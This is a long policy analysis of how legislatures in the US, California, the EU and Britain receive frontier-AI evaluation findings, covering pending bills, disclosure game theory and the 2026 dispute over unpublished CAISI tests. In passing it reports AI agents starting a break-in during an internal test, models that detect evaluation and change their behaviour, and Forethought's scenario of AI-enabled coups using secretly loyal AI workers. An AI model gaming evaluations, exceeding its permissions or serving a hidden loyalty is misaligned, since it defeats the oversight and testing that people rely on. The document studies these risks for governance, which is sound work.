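Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and referrals to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill takes many of its definitions almost word for word from SB 53, but it defines an incident more broadly. Loss of control of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model.

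An event like the Hugging Face break-in would probably count as an incident, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The developer would have 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI was reportedly unaware of the break-in for about a week, so its deadline would have been roughly ten days after the event. The report would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

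Congress would learn of such an event through the under secretary's annual report, so it might not hear of a January 2029 incident until January 2030. The report must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Like California's report, it covers incidents and not evaluation findings. Large developers would also send the under secretary quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to pass these on to Congress.

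State attorneys general would have more access to developers' reports than Congress. Any of them could opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, while the House committee responsible for the law would have no statutory right to see the summaries. The sponsors presumably gave attorneys general access because the bill lets them sue developers. Congress could not sue under the bill, but it would have to decide whether the law was working.

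The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version, which members of Congress could read like anyone else. If the under secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the under secretary would have to review it. Members of Congress would have no right to request a review.

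Another exception could temporarily keep even the public report from Congress. A developer normally has to publish its risk assessments when it deploys a model. But if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons, it may send the report to the under secretary and postpone publication until it deploys the model without those obligations. A company that supplied a powerful hacking model only to intelligence agencies could use this exception for as long as the arrangement lasted.

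The bill's emergency provisions give Congress a much stronger position, because they leave the commerce secretary little room to summarise or delay. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Within three days of issuing or renewing such an order, the secretary would have to send a copy, the reasons for it and any technical assessment prepared for it to four committees: Senate Commerce, Senate Judiciary, House Judiciary, and House Energy and Commerce. These documents must be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The clause has no exception for trade secrets.

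But this duty begins only when the secretary acts. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may decide that the assessor is wrong, or that an order would cost too much, and issue no order. Twice a year the secretary must report to the committees on the use of the emergency power, including every order and the outcome of every hearing, but the bill does not list refused referrals among the required contents. Congress might therefore not learn when the executive sets aside a warning, and those are the decisions a legislature opposed to executive policy would most want to examine. One more sentence in the bill, requiring the secretary to report each referral and the response to it, would close this gap.

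The bill would make the emergency procedure the only way for the executive to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not avoid notifying Congress by relying on another statute. They might still avoid notification by giving a different reason for the restriction. For instance, the administration's export controls on Anthropic's models might fall outside the procedure if officials justified them as a way to keep technology from China.

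### The fight over preemption

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also affect what state legislatures learn, because it would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One could argue from the word "new" that SB 53 would survive, but Trahan's office named SB 53 as a target. Without the developers' reports, California's emergency office would have little to put in its annual report to the Legislature. The state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports, but the bill does not provide for passing them to state legislators.

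Trahan has since changed her mind about this clause. On 19 November she published an outline in which federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding only state laws that are less protective. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might proceed without him.

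*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on a combined package in November and a floor vote in December. Little time now remains. The bill's prospects in the next Congress are better in one respect, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but they will lack the votes to override a veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. He might accept a reporting duty, since it is less of a burden than a licence or a ban, but that is uncertain.

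### Other bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have 15 days to report, and penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might therefore not cover events like the break-in that prompted it, which OpenAI's agents began during an internal test, using an unreleased model.

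If the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both passed as written, some incidents would be reported to two departments, each with its own deadline and definition. Congress might then receive differing accounts, which could be useful because members could ask about specific discrepancies.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced AI systems, and a developer could not deploy such a system without taking part. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, drawing on what it had learned from the programme. Unlike the incident-reporting laws, the bill would therefore require a document for Congress that draws on government-run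 tests. But the department would choose which evidence to include, and Congress would have no automatic right to the results for a particular model.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* summarises the bill's aims as identifying AI risks and improving coordination between government and industry. The summary does not mention Congress as a recipient of findings. A statutory basis would still give Congress more influence over CAISI than it has now, because Congress could later add a reporting duty. None of the AI bills the committee approved in July had reached the House floor by mid-September.

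### The European Parliament

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and keep technical documentation that includes the results. They must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request, and report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the office a report on each such model and an initial report on each serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

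The Commission is the EU's executive, so this duty is again owed to an agency. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and, since August 2026, fine the provider. It must protect confidential information it obtains this way.

None of these documents goes automatically to the European Parliament. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission tells Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each year whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need changing. A general report on the Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that, though frontier models can change a great deal in that time. Parliament has no regular seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented and which advises the Commission. Members of Parliament can question commissioners or set up a committee of inquiry, much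 as American legislators can hold a hearing, but the Act does not ensure that they will have enough information to know what to ask.

The European Parliament helped write a law that requires companies to hand over test results on the most capable models, but it gave itself only a right to reviews of how the law works. That choice is defensible because the Commission enforces the law case by case, but it means that Europe's comparatively strict rules do little to help Parliament learn what the Commission knows.

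### Employees who go to the legislature

Employees can bypass an agency if the law protects them from retaliation. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to the Legislature. The attorney general will send the Legislature an anonymised, aggregated annual report on these disclosures and may also forward individual reports.

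California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, fills part of the gap by protecting employees who testify before a public body holding an investigation or hearing. But it covers only suspected violations of law, and a model can have an alarming capability without anyone having broken a law. An engineer who told a state senator about such a model would have a weaker claim to protection than one who told the attorney general.

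The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460, would protect AI workers who report a serious danger or a violation directly to a member or committee of Congress. Obernolte introduced it in the House, and Lieu is a co-sponsor. It has been in the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, a larger package by the same two members, H.R. 8516, includes support for AI whistleblowers and has not had a markup either.

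A US federal statute already prohibits interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress, which in principle covers the Commerce Department's model testers. In Britain, workers can make protected disclosures on many subjects to members of the House of Commons, among others. Neither rule permits an employee to give state secrets to just any legislator who asks.

Whistleblowers are good at revealing that officials or managers have ignored a warning. But their disclosures are a poor substitute for regular reports, because they come irregularly, give only one person's view, and depend on someone being willing to risk a career. They may be most useful for helping a committee work out which document to demand.

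### Should an agency do the filtering?

There is a serious case for routing developers' reports to legislators through agencies. An incident report may describe an unpatched flaw, and criminals are more likely to learn of it if the report circulates widely. California's Legislature accepted this argument in SB 53, which finds that disclosing these reports to the public could endanger safety or compromise the response to an incident. Raw evaluation results are also easy to misread, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A legislator might make a worse judgement from the transcripts alone than from a good summary.

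A company that expects a televised hearing on its report may be less candid, for example by interpreting "incident" as narrowly as possible. Agencies that promise confidentiality may get fuller reports, and they can often use them to fix problems that a legislature could only discuss.

These arguments depend on the agency having the expertise to judge frontier models, which an emergency-management office may not have. New York's office and the FRONTIER Act's under secretary could acquire it. But the bill would have the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, so the under secretary would depend on the secretary for the job. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an emergency order but could disregard the advice.

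An agency's expertise is also a better reason to add an explanation to the original report than to withhold the report. A law can provide both, as the FRONTIER Act does when it sends the committees an emergency order together with the reasons for it and the technical assessment. The Act also has the independent assessor report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. A drafter could add a congressional committee to that clause and let the under secretary send comments a week later. The committee would need secure storage and a few technically trained staff, and each additional reader would add some risk of a leak. That risk is a reason to limit how many people see the report, but it does not justify letting an official decide whether Congress sees a report that may call that official's own decisions into question.

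## Can disclosure shift power from the executive to the legislature?

A committee that receives an original report takes on some risk of a leak, and the risk is worth taking only if the committee can do something with what it learns. The claim that disclosure lets a legislature act against executive policy has four premises:

1. The executive knows more than the legislature about what frontier models can do.
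2. Because of this gap, legislators defer to the executive.
3. Findings would change some legislators' views.
4. Legislators who change their minds can take action that binds the executive.

If all four premises hold, a government that wants no new AI rules has good reason to keep findings to itself, and a legislature that obtains them gains power. Disclosure may still inform members and voters if any premise fails, but the executive can carry on as before. The 2026 dispute over unpublished US government evaluations is a practical test of these premises, though economists and political scientists had studied the underlying problems long before.

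The easiest premise to accept is that the executive knows more than the legislature, because government testers have evaluated models that the public has never used. But officials know only what they have tested and what developers have told them, so a legislative committee that obtained every government finding would still have incomplete information.

### What a finding is worth

A finding is valuable to a legislature if it leads to a better decision. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that a dangerous model does 100 units of harm unless the legislature restricts it. Restriction prevents all of that harm but does 30 units of harm itself, whether or not the model is dangerous. Without a test, an unrestricted model does 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average. That is less than 30, so the legislature should not restrict it. Restriction is better only if the probability that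 the model is dangerous is above 0.3.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The test flags 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, so 16 of the 24 flagged models, or about 67%, are dangerous.

| What the legislature knows | How often | Probability of danger | Better choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
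| No test result | – | 0.20 | Leave alone | 20 |
| Positive result | 24% | 0.67 | Restrict | 30 |
| Negative result | 76% | 0.05 | Leave alone | 5.3 |

With the test, the average loss is 0.24 × 30 + 0.76 × 5.3, or about 11.2. Sharing the result with the legislature is therefore worth 20 − 11.2 = 8.8 units per model. If leaks and other side effects of disclosure cause a loss greater than that, the legislature is better off not receiving the result.

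The whole gain from sharing comes from positive results, because only they change the decision. If the legislature can act on a positive result just one time in ten, sharing is worth only 0.88. An opponent of disclosure can therefore accept that the test is good and the finding alarming, and still argue that a weak legislature would gain too little to justify the risk of a leak. But an alarming finding can also raise the chance of action by bringing together members who would otherwise have ignored the subject. If that chance rose to three in ten, sharing would be worth 2.64.

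### Do legislators defer because they lack information?

Members of Congress cannot watch everything agencies do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of deciding where to look. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee inspects an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives outsiders ways to complain about an agency and investigates when they do. The second takes Congress less time and effort, so a committee that seems idle may be relying on it rather than giving up control.

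Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress waits for complaints, works only if somebody outside the agency notices the problem. A farmer notices when a subsidy stops, but a hospital would not notice that officials had ignored a test showing that a model could help criminals attack it. A developer notices at once if the government delays its release, and can afford lobbyists. If Congress relies on complaints about AI policy, it will probably hear more about excessive caution than about ignored warnings. Publishing findings would give the hospital something to complain about, while a regular report to a committee would work more like a patrol, since Congress would not have to wait for a complaint.

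But more information may not help if members defer because they wouldn't understand it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which a government needs experts to manage a complex technology, but legislators, judges and voters then struggle to follow what the experts do. In the nineteenth century, American lawmakers let expert commissions set railway rates because they could not do it quickly or knowledgeably enough themselves. Judges have deferred for similar reasons. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during a technical air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

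Scholars disagree about how much control legislatures lose when they delegate decisions to expert officials. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects these officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Another camp thinks oversight is extensive enough to prevent this. Which camp is right about AI depends on how well legislators can check what officials say, and that varies from question to question.

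Caputo separates understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. Disclosure helps members of Congress establish responsibility even if they never fully understand the reasons. A member who has no idea whether 11 hours or 270 hours better describes what GPT-5.6 Sol can do can still establish that a tester sent a warning on a certain date, that a particular official read it, and that the official did nothing.

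The damage from misunderstanding a test also depends on how the cost of restriction compares with the harm it would prevent. In the worked example, a member who mistakes a positive result for proof of danger still makes the right choice, because restriction costs 30 units and prevents an expected harm of 67. If restriction cost 80 units, the same mistake would lead the member to the wrong choice. Committees therefore need technical advice most when the costs and benefits of acting are close. Caputo suggests that AI itself could help by explaining technical material and letting Congress search large records cheaply. That would make oversight less dependent on scarce experts, although a committee should be wary of relying on a developer's model to explain an evaluation of that developer's products.

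Experts can be wrong too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and argues that disclosure is then no longer an adequate remedy. Rost compared only six governance arrangements and was the only rater, so he presents the broader pattern as a hypothesis. Still, such gaming would weaken the case for disclosure. If it cut the test's catch rate from 80% to 40%, a positive result would raise the probability of danger only to 0.5, and sharing results would be worth 3.2 units instead of 8.8. The legislature would also receive more false reassurance, as the officials already do.

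### When officials can say anything

Legislators might ask officials for a summary instead of demanding the results. How much they learn depends on whether they can check the summary. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of such exchanges into two groups. In one, the informed party can say anything, and in the other, it can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what it says.

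*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver does not and can say anything about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and communication is more informative when the two want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist but confirmed the theorem.

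Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Parliament wants a restriction exactly as strict as the danger, while the minister always wants one 0.1 weaker. If Parliament believed precise figures, the minister would understate each by 0.1, so Parliament would stop taking them at face value. The minister can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. Parliament then chooses the average of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the danger is exactly 0.7, the minister wants a restriction of 0.6, halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either report. The minister prefers the weaker restriction when the danger is lower than 0.7 and the stronger one when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie. If the minister wants restrictions at least 0.25 weaker than Parliament does, no report is credible.

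The branches do not have to agree completely for the legislature to believe what officials report. In the example with the test, the legislature puts the cost of restriction at 30. Officials who put it anywhere between about 5 and 67 would also want to restrict flagged models and leave the others alone, so the legislature can believe them. But officials who put the cost at 80, perhaps because they fear losing a technological race with China, would not want to restrict even flagged models. They would call every model safe, so a sensible legislature would learn nothing from their reports.

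A briefing by officials is least informative when the executive and the legislature disagree most, which is also when the legislature has the most reason to want the facts. In that situation, records that members or their advisers can check are much more useful than a summary.

### What silence reveals

Officials who cannot lie about a result may still refuse to share it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed why refusing may not protect them, using the example of a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is the other founding paper on this kind of disclosure, and Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

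Suppose everyone knows that an agency has tested an AI model and wants it to look safe. An agency with the best possible result will publish it. Legislators then know that an agency that stays silent has a worse result, so an agency with the second-best result will publish too. The same reasoning applies to each lower result, until only an agency with the worst one has nothing to gain from publishing, and legislators can infer that result from its silence. In Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman conceals, and the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

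The argument assumes that the listener can detect withholding and absorb everything the speaker discloses. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts and found that the salesman may then present the most favourable ones. If a committee has time for only three of an agency's twenty test results, the agency will show it the three most reassuring. A careful member could still infer that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but could not tell how bad they are.

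Withholding is harder to detect if legislators don't know whether a test took place. Milgrom mentioned this case as a promising extension for later work. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers conceal forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, makes the general point that the success of hiding bad news depends on how likely the audience thinks the sender is to have any.

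In the worked example, suppose that the government tests half of all models and releases only negative results. Of 100 models:

- It doesn't test 50, of which 10 are dangerous.
- It tests the other 50 and flags 12, of which 8 are dangerous. It says nothing about these.
- It announces that the remaining 38 passed.

The legislature hears nothing about 62 models, of which 18 are dangerous. A model it hears nothing about therefore has an 18/62, or 0.29, probability of being dangerous, just below the 0.3 at which restricting it would be worthwhile. Even a perfectly rational legislature that knows exactly what the government is doing would leave every model unrestricted, including the 12 that failed.

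If the government tested more than about 53% of models, the legislature would have enough reason to restrict any model for which officials released no results. Officials who want to avoid restrictions could respond by testing less. A law that requires them to release results but not to test could therefore leave everyone, including the officials, knowing less. Even when missing results do justify restriction, relying on them is less accurate than using actual results, because the legislature has to restrict many safe models that nobody tested.

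The legislature could solve much of this problem with a list of the models the government has tested. If it knew which 50 models were on the list, it could infer that the 12 the government said nothing about had failed, and the probability of danger for each would be 0.67. The list would reveal little about how to misuse a model, and a committee could also use it to decide what to request or, if necessary, subpoena.

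Officials may also withhold a positive result because it could help an attacker, even if they expect the legislature to agree with them. Or they may be unsure how legislators will react. *Silence is Safest*, by Bond and Zeng, examines non-disclosure when the audience's preferences are uncertain. One member of Congress may see a powerful hacking model as a reason for restrictions, and another as a reason to buy it for the government. An agency that cannot predict which view will prevail may prefer to disclose neither good nor bad results. Its silence is then weaker evidence of danger than silence from an agency that always publishes good news.

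### Would findings change votes?

A legislator from the president's party may fully understand a finding and still vote with the president. Legislators who oppose their own president could lose a committee post, a primary election or help with other bills. Members of the opposition may already want restrictions, in which case the finding gives them a better argument for a vote they would have cast anyway.

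Party loyalty doesn't stop oversight altogether. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that congressional committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies, and they see policy motives for doing so even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. They also note that oversight helps committee chairs look good to constituents and interest groups. A chair can get this benefit from a well-publicised hearing without putting the president's policy to a vote.

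To affect legislation, a finding has to sway enough members near the middle. If the president's party holds the House by 220 seats to 215, three defectors can give the other side a majority when everyone votes. Findings about AI may have a better chance of swaying members than findings on older subjects, because party positions on AI are less settled. After the House's April demonstration of models with their safeguards disabled, for instance, a Republican wanted guardrails.

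But disclosure can also make members more supportive of the executive. Members who watched Mythos find software flaws became keener to give the model to federal agencies. People who support disclosure because they expect it to lead to restrictions may be wrong about how members will interpret the findings.

### The veto and INS v. Chadha

In the United States, persuading a majority of legislators is often not enough, because overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the House, that is 290 votes if all 435 members vote. An opposition party with 215 seats would need support from 75 members of the president's party, rather than the three needed for a simple majority.

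Congress used to give the executive powers by statute while letting one or both chambers cancel particular uses of them, an arrangement called the legislative veto. Under one immigration law, either chamber could overrule the attorney general's decision to suspend a person's deportation. In 1975 the House used this provision against Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in INS v. Chadha (1983). It held that when Congress changes people's legal rights in this way, both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president to sign or veto.

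Since Chadha, Congress has been able to block executive action only by passing a law. In 2019, for example, both chambers voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds required, and the emergency continued.

Chadha makes less difference when the executive's policy is to do nothing. A legislative veto could have cancelled a decision to approve a dangerous model for export, but it could not have imposed a restriction that the president refused to impose. Congress always needed a law to do that. Even before 1983, if Congress had learned that officials were ignoring a danger, the president could have vetoed a bill to address it.

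A finding gives Congress more leverage when the executive needs its consent. The president cannot veto either chamber's refusal to pass a spending bill or the Senate's refusal to confirm a nominee. Congress can also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. A fight over one AI rule can hold up soldiers' pay or close government offices, but these methods still give Congress more influence than a one-in-ten chance of passing a standalone law would suggest.

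Congress might instead try to have independent officials act on the findings. That became harder on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter. According to Caputo, the ruling ended a ninety-year period in which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. If Congress now gives an executive agency power to restrict dangerous models, it should expect the president to control that agency's leaders. Congress could still send findings to advisers within the legislative branch, but those advisers could not enforce restrictions.

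British governments have no equivalent of the presidential veto. Either House of Parliament can annul many ministerial regulations, a power similar to the one Congress lost in Chadha. MPs almost never use it because the government normally has a majority in the Commons. A finding therefore still has influence mainly when the government's own backbenchers use it to press ministers.

### Knowledge that members cannot use in public

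A legislature normally acts when some members persuade the rest. If only a few members are allowed to see a finding, and they are barred from repeating it, they have to ask their colleagues to vote on trust. Constituents cannot press those colleagues to listen, because the finding is kept from the public too.

American surveillance law provides an example. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues that the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act in a way that would anger Americans. He could not explain what he meant, and Congress extended the relevant powers for four years. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme by statute in 2015. Other things had changed by then, including President Obama's position, but public disclosure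 clearly achieved something that Wyden's private knowledge had not.

Rost's account of accountability helps explain why. Drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, he says accountability requires information about what someone has done, a debate in which they must justify it, and a judgement with consequences. A secret briefing may supply the information without allowing much debate, and Congress may be unable to impose consequences over a veto. Rost rates the US system for regulating AI medical devices as strong on accountability because it has all three. The regulator publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of reported harms. Advisory committees and Congress can question the regulator, and it can withdraw a device from the market.

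Legislators can still make some use of secret information. A congressional committee can change a secret programme's budget in a classified document, and a few well-informed members may privately persuade officials to change course. But both depend heavily on the informed members holding the right committee posts. A finding that justifies a new law for the whole AI industry will usually need an unclassified version that members can discuss openly.

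### Preventing a seizure of power

The case for disclosure looks different if the danger is that someone will use AI to take over the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Such systems would surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and would be far more capable than any that existed when the paper came out.

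Today, someone planning a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse. Forethought worries that AI workers could replace them and be loyal only to a president or company chief, or could have secret loyalties. A third risk is that only a few executives or officials would have access to the most capable models. They could use these models to design weapons, hack military systems or find weaknesses in a constitution, while nobody else had comparable help or knew what was possible.

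Forethought wants developers to share information about their models' capabilities, including models they use only internally. Ideally they would publish it. Where publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose intellectual property, they should still tell a significant number of their employees, officials in the executive, expert bodies, and legislators, including several from each major party. Independent auditors should have enough access to check that the information is accurate and any redactions are appropriate.

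This proposal would share information about capabilities, which doesn't require giving every recipient access to them. A legislator can learn that a model can break into military networks without getting an account that lets them do it. Forethought would not share military capabilities widely, and would at first give powerful hacking capabilities only to people securing critical systems.

Disclosure for this purpose relies less on Congress being able to pass a law. A legislator who learns that a president has exclusive control of such a model can alert courts, military officers, state governments and the public. Somebody planning a coup may give up if enough people would recognise the preparations. If each informed person independently has a 20% chance of noticing a plot and raising the alarm, and a 2% chance of leaking the finding to someone dangerous, then informing ten people instead of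 one raises the chance of an alarm from 20% to 89% and the chance of a leak from 2% to 18%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a coup would be than a leak, and on how likely a plot is.

Ten people from the president's party would not act independently, since the same loyalty might keep them all quiet. This is a good reason to include several parties. It also suggests that briefing only the majority's leaders would do little to prevent a coup by the head of their own party.

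An obvious weakness of the proposal is that a leader determined to seize power could stop the briefings. Forethought acknowledges that such a leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that some cannot be removed unilaterally, that others become harder to remove once well established, and that a leader who sees no clear opportunity for a coup might never consider one. After Slaughter, a president can more easily dismiss overseers inside the executive, which strengthens the case for informing people he cannot dismiss, such as members of Congress. If legally required briefings suddenly stopped, the members receiving them would at least know that something had changed.

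### The case for a single, fast decision

Some dangers leave no time for a legislature to deliberate. Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 70 (1788) that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. He also thought a single executive makes it easier to identify who is at fault. Caputo sees a similar concern in Slaughter, which concentrates responsibility in the president so the public can more easily know whom to blame.

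Delay can remove most of a finding's value. Suppose that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, spread evenly over 100 days, and that restricting a model itself does 30 units of harm whenever it begins. On the day of a positive result, restriction would prevent an expected 67 units of harm. After 55 days, it would prevent only 30, and would no longer be worthwhile. Congress seldom passes a contested law within 55 days, while an official with emergency powers could act on the day of the result.

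Sharing findings with more people might also make the official slower or less effective. A leak could warn a foreign government that the United States had discovered its plans. Officials who expect political opponents to read every preliminary finding may stop asking testers for frank opinions. If the president is competent and shares the legislature's aims, disclosure brings the legislature little benefit to offset these drawbacks, because the president would make the same decision the legislature would make with the same information.

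Much of the argument depends on that last condition. In the worked example, a president who puts the cost of restriction at 80 will quickly and decisively choose not to restrict a dangerous model. Speed helps only if the decision is right, and a legislature that never sees the finding cannot tell whether it was. Voters also can't hold the president responsible for ignoring a warning they have never heard about, so Hamilton's case for clear responsibility is also a reason to disclose the warning eventually.

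A need for speed justifies letting one person decide before consulting others, but doesn't by itself justify keeping the evidence from the legislature afterwards. Congress can authorise emergency action in advance and require an explanation soon afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act would with its three-day deadline for sending emergency orders to committees. This barely slows the executive in the most urgent cases. It still exposes the evidence to more people, so an objector has to show that telling those committees, even after the order, would be more dangerous than leaving the president's judgement unchecked.

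## The dispute over unpublished US government evaluations in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration began restricting who could use new AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the summer it also wrote rules for testing future models before release. It kept those rules private and stopped publishing most of its test results, and members of Congress from both parties asked for more information. Their requests provide limited evidence about whether a legislature can influence executive policy without evaluation findings, because the members who pressed hardest also lacked the votes to require an answer.

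### A letter in May and an order in June

On 13 May, the day Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee, 19 House Republicans and 16 House Democrats wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office is part of the Executive Office of the President. In their letter (Office of Representative Latta, 2026), they cited Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were unpatched when the company announced the model.

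The members wanted Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to plan for a flood of such discoveries and to give trusted defenders access to models like Mythos. They also wanted the government to notice sudden jumps in what models can do. Officials would work out which kinds of flaw a model can reliably find or exploit, how many tokens each useful one takes, and how well safeguards prevent misuse. The members asked for "a mechanism for timely congressional briefings" whenever a new capability affected national security or critical infrastructure.

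The members gave Cairncross until 12 June to brief their staff and until 27 June to reply in writing. It is unclear whether he did either. Even a full reply might have contained little about any particular model, because they had asked for a plan for handling future findings, not CAISI's existing assessments.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. In it, he rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but gives officials 60 days to set up two linked processes. In the first, officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).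 In the second, a developer can volunteer a covered model for government testing up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else. Selected "trusted partners" can then use it before the public does.

The order expressly avoids making any of this a licence requirement. The threshold for covering a model is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share it only with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". If so, the committees that oversee the policy might not learn why a model counts as dangerous, even when the company that developed it does.

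The order included much of the substance of what the 35 members wanted: government tests of cyber capability, early access for defenders and a clearinghouse for software flaws. But officials were already drafting an order by 24 May, and Mythos had alarmed them as well as Congress. Industry was also lobbying over the terms. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials wanted 14. The letter may have helped, but nobody outside the administration can tell whether the order would have been different without it.

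### CAISI stops publishing

Within about a week of the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI went on testing models and working with other agencies, so the executive branch still had the findings, but Congress and the public lost one of their few sources of information on frontier models other than the companies that build them. Cairncross was also the official whom 35 members of Congress had asked to arrange briefings.

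The White House did not give a detailed explanation. A spokeswoman called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" and said the administration was working closely together. But some officials believed Cairncross and his allies were fighting for more control over evaluations. They also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power.

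Security is another plausible reason for the pause. The new tests of hacking ability were classified, and a public CAISI report might have revealed roughly where the secret threshold lay. That would justify a delay while officials agreed on what was safe to publish. It is a weaker explanation for November, when the Associated Press reported that the unit was still not publishing, because the administration had finished the testing framework more than three months earlier.

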